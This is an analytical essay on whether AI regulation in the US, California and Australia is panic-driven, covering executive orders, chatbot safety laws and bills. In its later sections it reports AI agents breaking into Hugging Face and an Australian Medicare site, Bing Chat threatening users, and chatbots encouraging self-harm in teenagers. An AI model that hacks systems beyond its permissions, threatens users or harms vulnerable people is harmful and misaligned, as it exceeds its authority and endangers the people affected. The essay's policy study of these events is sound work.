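Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, counted over 100 tasks that Biden's order assigned to more than 50 federal bodies, and found that it largely added to existing laws and agencies. AGORA's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. Even the part on safety and security, which contains the reporting duties, consists largely of studies and guidance.

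| Task | Time allowed | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on the largest models and clusters | 90 days | Commerce Department, then developers and cluster owners |
| Propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | 90 days | Commerce Department, then cloud companies if the rules became final |
| Assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure | 90 days, then yearly | Federal agencies |
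| Report on how financial firms should manage AI-related cyber risks | 150 days | Treasury |
| Test the use of AI to find flaws in government software | 180 days | Defense and Homeland Security |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely | 270 days | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Plan tools that test models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers | 270 days | Energy Department |

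Biden's order cites hardly any evidence. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, without giving figures for any of them. But several of the tasks it gave officials were meant to collect the missing evidence before anyone imposed heavier duties. Newsom's expert group later recommended much the same approach for California.

The charge of overbreadth has some force, because Biden's order dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, scientific research and workers' rights as well as safety. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Trump later blamed Biden for placing "bureaucratic constraints" on American developers. For most developers the constraints were still guidance, but they had reason to expect binding rules. Once officials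 had written safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, the order gave them 240 days to begin making suitable parts compulsory. If officials kept to the timetable, that period ended in December 2024.

Some activists thought the order too weak. Boak and O'Brien report that it appeared only to ask agencies to review how they used AI in criminal justice, while the EU was about to ban some police uses of facial recognition. An order can cover many subjects and do little about each, so the number of topics is a poor measure of how much it does.

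### What Biden was afraid of

President Biden's fears about AI are unusually well documented because his aides described them to reporters. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He also believed the government had acted too late on social media. The Independent's *Why Biden is so concerned about AI* reports that he joked at the signing about a fake recording of his voice: "When the hell did I say that?"

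People remember that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said that if the president had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, which goes further than Reed's remark, the basis for the claim. The film opened in July 2023, nine months after the Blueprint and in the same month as the companies' first commitments, so it cannot have started the administration's work on AI.

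Alarm did affect the pace, and perhaps some of the content. The mention of models that escape human control and the reports on self-replication reflect the fear of rogue AI. But fake images and voices, which Biden had encountered himself, led only to guidance on labelling AI-generated material, when he could have asked Congress for a ban. Aides have an interest in showing a president as engaged and quick to act, so their stories are better evidence of his mood than of why particular clauses were included. The meetings they describe were fairly thorough. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and he reportedly told one group of advocates to take as long as they needed.

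### Completed on time and revoked in a day

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claims that agencies completed every first-year task, more than a hundred in all, on schedule. The claim comes from the administration that gave the instructions, and completing a task could mean only publishing a plan or proposing a rule. Still, the agencies did real work, so in this respect the order was more than symbolic.

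Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th item on a list of Biden's actions. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. The repeal resulted from a change of government rather than an effort to repair the order, since the new administration had not first examined how the order worked.

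### Trump's orders of 2025

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In it he told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and asked officials for an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The title presupposed that barriers existed, so this review, like Ontario's hearings on pit bulls, came after the decision. A mistake would do less harm here than in Ontario, because officials could keep any guidance they found useful.

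Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with listed laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that the United States was in a race with its adversaries. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but gave no estimate of what any state law cost.

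The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The president was therefore using an executive order to pursue what Congress had just declined to enact. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one had limited effect. New York, Illinois and California went on to enact more AI laws, and federal pressure was only part of the reason Colorado replaced its own.

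### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026) presents this as a sharp turn in the *Scientific American* report *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a note by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, attributes the move to the arrival of new frontier models.

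*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, justifies the order in general terms, saying that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations". The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds the protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Neither document cites a test result or an attack. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face a month after the order, so the hack cannot have been the trigger event.

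Much of the order is about defending government networks, with deadlines of 30 days. The part on frontier models gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well models carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary access scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, a developer would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

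Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he put it off because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. The twelve-day delay therefore seems to have narrowed the order, much as the last week of bargaining had narrowed California's SB 53. Even if security officials were alarmed, industry still had enough influence to restrain them.

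A test of what a model can do identifies dangerous models better than a count of training operations, and it avoids most of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos described. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it covers the right models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials presented the finished scheme to leading companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The scheme also appeared not to cover models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

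Critics with opposite views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. The scheme is voluntary, so the comparison looks overstated. But if customers come to prefer government-reviewed models, small developers may feel they have little choice but to take part, and they cannot prepare for criteria they have never seen.

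Biden's order made the reports compulsory, but the criteria were public and no known model met the general threshold. Trump's scheme is optional, but it may give officials much closer access to a model, based on criteria that outsiders cannot examine. Neither order rested on published evidence of how likely a serious attack was. In 2023 the government had to guess about models that nobody had built, but by June 2026 it could at least test existing models for the ability it feared.

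### Fear of losing to China

The administration has justified its other orders mainly on grounds of competition. Trump argues that the industry must stay unregulated so that the United States keeps its lead over China, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. In the June order, the administration also refers to "global AI dominance" and to refusing to stifle innovation.

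Fear of losing to China can distort judgement in the same way as fear of AI, since probability neglect, as Sunstein describes it, applies to vivid bad outcomes of any kind. A president who dwells on the prospect of Chinese dominance in AI may not ask how much a particular American rule would change its likelihood. Showing that regulation is making the country lose its lead would require at least two figures: the delay a rule causes and the size of the lead. The reasons given in these orders include neither.

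The concern has some basis. Nolan describes new models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close" to the best American ones. The administration could also reply that companies invest according to the rules they expect in five years, so a light duty today may discourage them if they think a heavy one will follow. That is a fair argument for stable rules, including moderate ones, but it supports the complaint about conflicting state laws better than it supports having no rules.

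The deregulatory orders were also made quickly and on thin evidence, so anyone who treats these as marks of panic in a safety law should count them here too. But there was little sign of a public outcry behind the orders, and by 2026 public pressure favoured regulation. Rivalry with China did not rule out cooperation either. Official talks between the two countries on AI resumed in May 2026, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The rivalry looks more like a settled belief among officials and executives than a panic, though settled beliefs can also go untested.

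### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the stated reason is that today's systems go well beyond what the old term described. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order contains no penalties and places no duties on private parties. Its one possible consequence is a legal definition that the president's science adviser must propose by 28 November. Only Congress could enact the definition, which could then change which products fall under existing laws.

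This is symbolic in the everyday sense, but it does not meet the mark of symbolism used for the other laws, because nobody claims that it protects anyone. It could also make safety harder to debate. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy group, objects that "superintelligence" already means AI that is vastly superhuman and therefore very hard to control.

### The White House accord

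On the same day Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is not an order, and no court or agency can enforce it as such. It came 75 days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) places it amid rising concern about safety and calls for regulation. The companies promised four layers of control:

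- monitoring of models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and measures to stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes faults;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the work.

The evidence for acting was good, since AI agents had by then broken into real organisations' systems, and the first promise addresses that danger directly. The accord's means are much weaker. It has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are. Many developers already had internal safety teams. IANS, relaying a report by India Narrative, adds that the government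 still depends on the companies' own assurances because it cannot yet independently assess the most advanced systems.

By the test applied to the other measures, the accord was largely symbolic when the companies signed it, but it could become more than that. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, which gives outsiders something to check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, although the accord says only that this may make sense "over time". In 2023 Biden turned some of the companies'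 earlier promises into duties about three months after they made them.

Existing law may matter sooner. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies, and a company that advertised an independent audit but never held it might face a deception claim. More directly, if a signatory writes the accord's promises into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can enforce them until the company changes the framework. The White House agreement would then be enforceable under one of the state AI laws that Trump set out to curb in December 2025.

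## Laws proposed soon after a shocking event

Most of the AI measures described so far were not responses to one particular event, although the EU's ban on systems that make intimate images was. The Dangerous Dogs Act followed an attack on a child. Legislators dealing with AI have faced similar situations twice, after teenagers who had confided in chatbots took their own lives and after AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. If shocking events tend to produce bad laws, the five marks should be easy to find in these two cases.

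### SB 243 and the deaths before it

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His family's lawsuit made the news that October. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* and the staff analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

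| Date | Deaths and lawsuits | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Setzer dies | |
| 23 October 2024 | The New York Times reports his family's lawsuit | |
| 30 January 2025 | | Padilla introduces the bill |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, dies after months of talking to ChatGPT | |
| 3 June 2025 | | The Senate passes it |
| 26 August 2025 | The New York Times reports Raine's case | |
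| 4 September 2025 | | The Assembly weakens it |
| 11 September 2025 | | The legislature passes the final text |
| 13 October 2025 | | Governor Newsom signs it |

California's chatbot bill was signed 256 days after its introduction, about as long as SB 53 took, and 355 days after news of the first lawsuit. It looks hasty only if one counts from the report of Raine's death, 16 days before final passage, and by then it had already been through the Senate and two Assembly committees. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says that Raine's case and leaked Meta documents about "romantic" chats with children brought the bill more public attention.

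Legislators weakened the bill despite the attention. Nine days after the Times report, they dropped independent audits, exempted smart speakers and many video game characters, and cut back the reminders that users are talking to a machine. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the result "little more than value signaling". TechNet, a trade association, still thought the definition too broad. It asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview would be meeting a user's "social needs". Five senators had voted against the bill in June, but only three opposed the final version, according to Senator Padilla's office. Senators may have been reluctant to vote against it after another death, or they may have found less to object to in the weaker bill.

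The evidence was vivid but thin. The staff analysis describes three deaths and a Texas boy whose chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. Much of this came from lawsuits, so it was one side's account. The analysis also cites research in which 12% of companion chatbot users turned to them out of loneliness and 14% for mental health or personal problems. In a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, the few who treated it as a companion were lonelier than the rest, but lonely people may be more likely to want a companion. The analysis gives no figure for how often chatbots worsen or relieve suicidal thoughts, and it cites no study of how well the bill's main remedies work, such as reminders and referrals to a crisis line.

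As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. The state health department expected to handle the companies' annual reports, due from July 2027, with its existing staff. The law is still more than symbolic, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the state's effort. A larger weakness is that the added protections apply only to known minors, so a company that does not find out its users' ages owes minors little extra.

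### The bill Newsom thought too broad

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexual conversation, or putting flattery ahead of facts or the child's safety. In his veto message, reproduced in California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom mentioned "a handful of disturbing instances" and warned that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

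The bill's supporters had better evidence of exposure than the sponsors of SB 243. A coalition led by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that about a third of users had had negative experiences. In tests, the group had also easily gotten harmful advice from several chatbots. This evidence shows that many children could be harmed, but it doesn't measure how many are.

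Trade associations objected that the definition would cover general-purpose chatbots. It did, and the staff analysis makes clear that this was deliberate. Raine had used ChatGPT, so a narrower definition would have missed the death that legislators were talking about. The standard was a more serious problem. A chatbot's answers vary, and ordinary advice on losing weight might encourage a user whose eating disorder the company doesn't know about. However many precautions a developer took, it could not honestly promise that this was beyond its product's foreseeable capability. Newsom's objection was therefore fair, and AB 1064 was overbroad.

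Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless" and expensive pressure campaign. Fortune (2025) cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills. The companies probably had some influence, but the bill's text did contain the fault they pointed to.

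### Infant seats and school buses

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, calls laws proposed soon after a shocking event "panic policies". In The Fulcrum's *Beware of Panic Policies*, he takes an example from the legal scholars Steve Calandrillo and Nolan Anderson. In November 2001, when Americans were anxious about flying, the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed that every infant on a plane should have a separate seat. Parents would have had to buy another ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. A group of paediatricians calculated that even if nobody switched to driving and a seat cost only $20 a trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved. The aviation regulator rejected the proposal.

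The other proposal followed a series of school bus accidents in the 1960s and 1970s. It would have made buses safer but 25% more expensive, and Frazier thinks school districts would have kept their old buses longer. The calculation about infant seats is strong evidence, but he gives no figures for this claim about buses.

In both examples, a safety rule makes the safer choice more expensive, which pushes people towards a more dangerous one. Frazier suspects that chatbot bans would have a similar effect. Psychiatrists are scarce, especially in rural areas, and a teenager who loses access to a chatbot, or is ashamed to use one, may get no help at all. He also doubts that the reported cases reflect the typical user's experience.

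Frazier's comparison works only if chatbots help more troubled teenagers than they harm, much as flying is safer than driving. The aviation regulator knew the death rates for planes and cars, but Frazier offers no such figures for chatbots. He is also arguing against bans, so his argument counts against AB 1064 but hardly at all against SB 243, which left the chatbots available and required referrals to human help. He accepts that there may be a case for banning some uses.

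The bills' supporters reply that the deaths were not freak accidents, because companies designed the products to win children's affection and keep them talking, and that more deaths would follow unless the design changed. They also object to waiting while millions of children use the products. Raine's mother Maria, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), said that her son was an early adopter and that many parents "did not understand the dangers back then". These are good reasons to require safeguards and collect data, but they do not show that a ban would do more good than harm.

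### A replacement within a year

Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Raine. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much more extensive ones. Companies must establish users' ages or treat everyone as a child. They must also assess risks, undergo independent audits and, by default, limit children to two hours a day. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

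The replacement resembles a later repair in some ways, since legislators closed the gap over users whose age a company does not know and restored the audits. But the earlier law was too weak, whereas Parliament softened the Dangerous Dogs Act because it was too harsh. The gap came from the concessions of September 2025, so bargaining explains it better than panic does. Legislators also avoided the main fault of AB 1064 by requiring "reasonable measures" against harmful chatbot behaviour rather than requiring that chatbots be incapable of it.

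Adam's Law goes further than SB 243, and adults may have to prove their age or accept a child's settings. Its default one-hour limit on continuous use might also interrupt a teenager who is getting help, the sort of side effect Frazier warns about. Yet OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, publicly supported the law, and legislators finished it more than a year after the case became news.

California passed a blunter measure in the same package, a ban on making or selling toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The ban lasts four years, so legislators will have to revisit it if they want to keep it.

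### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the government until September.

The first bill in the US Congress came a week after the Hugging Face attack became public. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The details below come mainly from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*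 (2026).

| Bill | Made public in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June | Require incident reports, audits and safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes |
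| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | Tell the standards agency NIST to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | October | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack |

The bill to ban superintelligence comes closest to panic-driven lawmaking. It revives the pause that earlier AI laws had left out, and its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without permission, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face had just done. If that ability alone met the definition, the bill would prohibit models that exist today, which few people would call superintelligent.

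The liability bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is much better aimed. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would extend an existing law against computer hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its AI agent could hack.

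Some of the proposals predated the alarm. The FRONTIER Act came out a month before the attack. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their existing bill to set up a federal programme for testing AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports the two senators' claim that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. He also attributes the new energy to recent public warnings by Anthropic and OpenAI employees that AI threatened human existence.

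Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Chris Painter, the president of the testing group METR, testified that agents often act too fast for people to supervise them in detail, and asked for more public information about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" accord that the companies had signed at the White House the day before. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

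Several AI executives had called for binding rules. Hawley distrusted them because he thought they wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a part in writing the rules. President Trump rejected their appeals in a post on 14 September, writing that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, planned no action before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties in the Senate had also stalled by 29 September.

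Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act 68 days after the attack on a six-year-old. Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December, more than 68 days after the attack on Hugging Face became public. States did enact laws on frontier AI that summer, but Illinois had finished its bill before the attack, and California's bill on independent verifiers was much older.

### Australia's inquiry and review

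The Australian parliament set up a committee on AI in August 2026, before the government knew about the Medicare incident. In October the committee advised the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also asked for a review of copyright, which has nothing to do with hacking. Australia had already been arguing with AI companies about copyright, so the committee seems to have used the moment to press an older demand.

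On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says he promised compulsory incident reports and a regulator that could impose large penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. But the review's recommendation, as quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider" such a duty. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the plan.

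The reporting duty has a clear purpose, because OpenAI could decide for itself whether to tell anyone. The case for new criminal offences is less certain, because it is unclear whether existing law would have been enough. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but also that police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

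Albanese does not seem to have exaggerated the incident. He reportedly called it minor, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The parliamentary committee has since published its final report with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that these recommendations do not themselves change the law.

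### Why there were so few statutes

The U.S. Congress passed nothing, even though the incidents were real, members of both parties were alarmed, and companies were asking for rules. This suggests that shocking events do not lead almost automatically to hasty laws. The bills alone are weak evidence of panic, because a member can introduce one without persuading anyone else.

However, institutional obstacles stopped good and bad bills alike in Congress, so their failure is not evidence of careful restraint. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, the House was in recess for six weeks, and the president could veto whatever passed. Lodge and Hood's comparison of Britain and Germany suggests that institutions determine how public pressure affects legislation. California, where one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, did legislate on chatbots, but even there the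 governor vetoed the broadest bill.

Pressure on Congress has increased since October. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. Still, the concern has lasted longer than a typical panic.

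The new Democratic majority takes over in January 2027 with 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump keeps his veto. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Democrats are already discussing safety standards and more monitoring. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join them in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. If Congress passes that bill, comparing it with the June 2026 text will show which provisions predate the attack on Hugging Face.

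## Whether legislating before the harm is a sign of panic

The Dangerous Dogs Act followed the death of one child and an attack on another, but no such case prompted the state frontier-model laws. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, nobody had reported an AI model causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

To call a law panicked is to call it disproportionate. With dog laws, one can at least compare the law with the number of bites, even if the bites were badly counted. Where nobody has been hurt, "disproportionate" needs another meaning. A law is disproportionate if its burdens outweigh the harm it can be expected to prevent, which depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad. It is also disproportionate if a less burdensome or more easily reversed rule would have protected people nearly as well. This second test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely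 the harm is. A six-month halt to all training is a heavier response than a duty to report test results, whatever one thinks of the danger.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the risk from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check an estimate against. If they are right, neither supporters nor opponents of the laws can show whether the laws are proportionate to the danger. Opponents can say only that the case for the laws is unproven, which is a weaker charge than panic.

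An early law may even be less likely to be driven by panic than a late one. The pressure described by Hunter and Brisbin and by Lodge and Hood usually begins with an injury. Legislators who act before a disaster are under less pressure to finish within weeks, and are more likely to go wrong by guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an AI-related catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a safety law would prevent one in ten such catastrophes, and complying with the law would cost the industry $100 million a year. The law's expected yearly saving is the yearly chance of the catastrophe multiplied by $10 billion, one tenth of the catastrophe's cost.

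| Chance of the catastrophe in a given year | Expected saving | Saving minus compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | –$99 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | –$90 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | $500 million | +$400 million |

The law is a waste of money if the chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000 and well worth its cost if the chance is 1 in 20. The Californian committees could not have told from the evidence before them which figure was more accurate, and neither tried to in its analysis of SB 1047. Two people can therefore agree about every known fact and still disagree about the law without either of them panicking.

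The break-even chance also depends on the other figures. If the law prevented only one catastrophe in a hundred, it would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 10. If the loss were $1 billion, the minimum for catastrophic damage under SB 53, the law would break even only if the catastrophe happened every year. Supporters' argument from expected losses therefore works only if the danger is far larger than the statutory minimum, or if the law is much cheaper or more effective than this one. Opponents usually think compliance is only part of the cost. If the law also deterred companies from making products worth $900 million a year, it would have to prevent ten times as much harm to break even.

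### The case for waiting

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legislators should usually leave new technology alone until it has done harm. He describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, and he uses Cohen's theory of moral panic to explain the fear. The Catholic Church, for example, welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" before it drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime and a Senate subcommittee held hearings, publishers adopted a strict code to keep the government from writing one.

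The elevator is his most useful example because it could kill people. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope that held up his platform. Even so, a New York department store soon had to remove its passenger elevator because customers refused to use it. Courts dealt with accidents under the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care, but legislatures added detailed statutes. New York forbade women to operate elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a law the operators' union presumably welcomed.

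These rules look foolish, but the example is weaker evidence than Dickinson suggests. Newspapers were already reporting elevator deaths, so the statutes came after the harm had begun. Some required safety clutches and automatic doors, which address the two obvious ways an elevator can kill someone. His other main examples concern books, magazines and comics, where the feared harm was to morals or authority. They are weak guides to a technology whose critics fear mass casualties.

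His second argument is about what legislators can know. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that a good rule requires both scientific facts and knowledge, scattered among millions of people, about their own circumstances and preferences. People often do not know what they prefer until they have to choose. After at least a century of interest in the question, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he sees little hope of writing wise rules for generative AI now. A guess is difficult to repeal once enacted, and the companies the rules were meant to restrain may end up with the most influence over them.

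This is a serious objection to a fixed technical threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations, which within three years had become a poor guide to which models were the most advanced. It has less force against a duty to report accidents, since legislators can require reports without knowing what will be in them. Waiting also involves ignorance, because anyone who recommends it is guessing that the first serious harm will be small enough to learn from.

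Dickinson's third argument is that existing law can already deal with harms caused by AI. When ChatGPT wrongly stated that an Australian mayor had been imprisoned for bribery, nobody needed a new statute to decide who was liable, because defamation depends on fault and publication, whoever or whatever composed the words. If a self-driving car crashes, courts can apply the rules on negligence and defective products. If nobody can trace what went wrong inside an opaque system, courts can presume carelessness from the accident itself or hold the maker liable without proof of fault. He concludes that restrictions should follow innovation, "not precede it".

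General law works well for harms of this size, but less well for the harms that the frontier-model laws define. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a pandemic would cost far more than any developer owns. Even without such a disaster, people harmed by an AI system may not know which company's model was involved.

Dickinson's position is closer to SB 1047 than his argument suggests. The final bill borrowed the standard of "reasonable care" from the common law he defends. It added a duty to write and publish safety plans, and a power for the state to sue over an imminent threat before anyone was injured.

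### Laws that produce evidence

The main reply is that waiting may not produce the evidence legislators are waiting for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce it. Its example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause, and had no commercial reason to publish one. Lawyers also advise companies against putting known dangers in writing, because a court may later see the document.

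Casper and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

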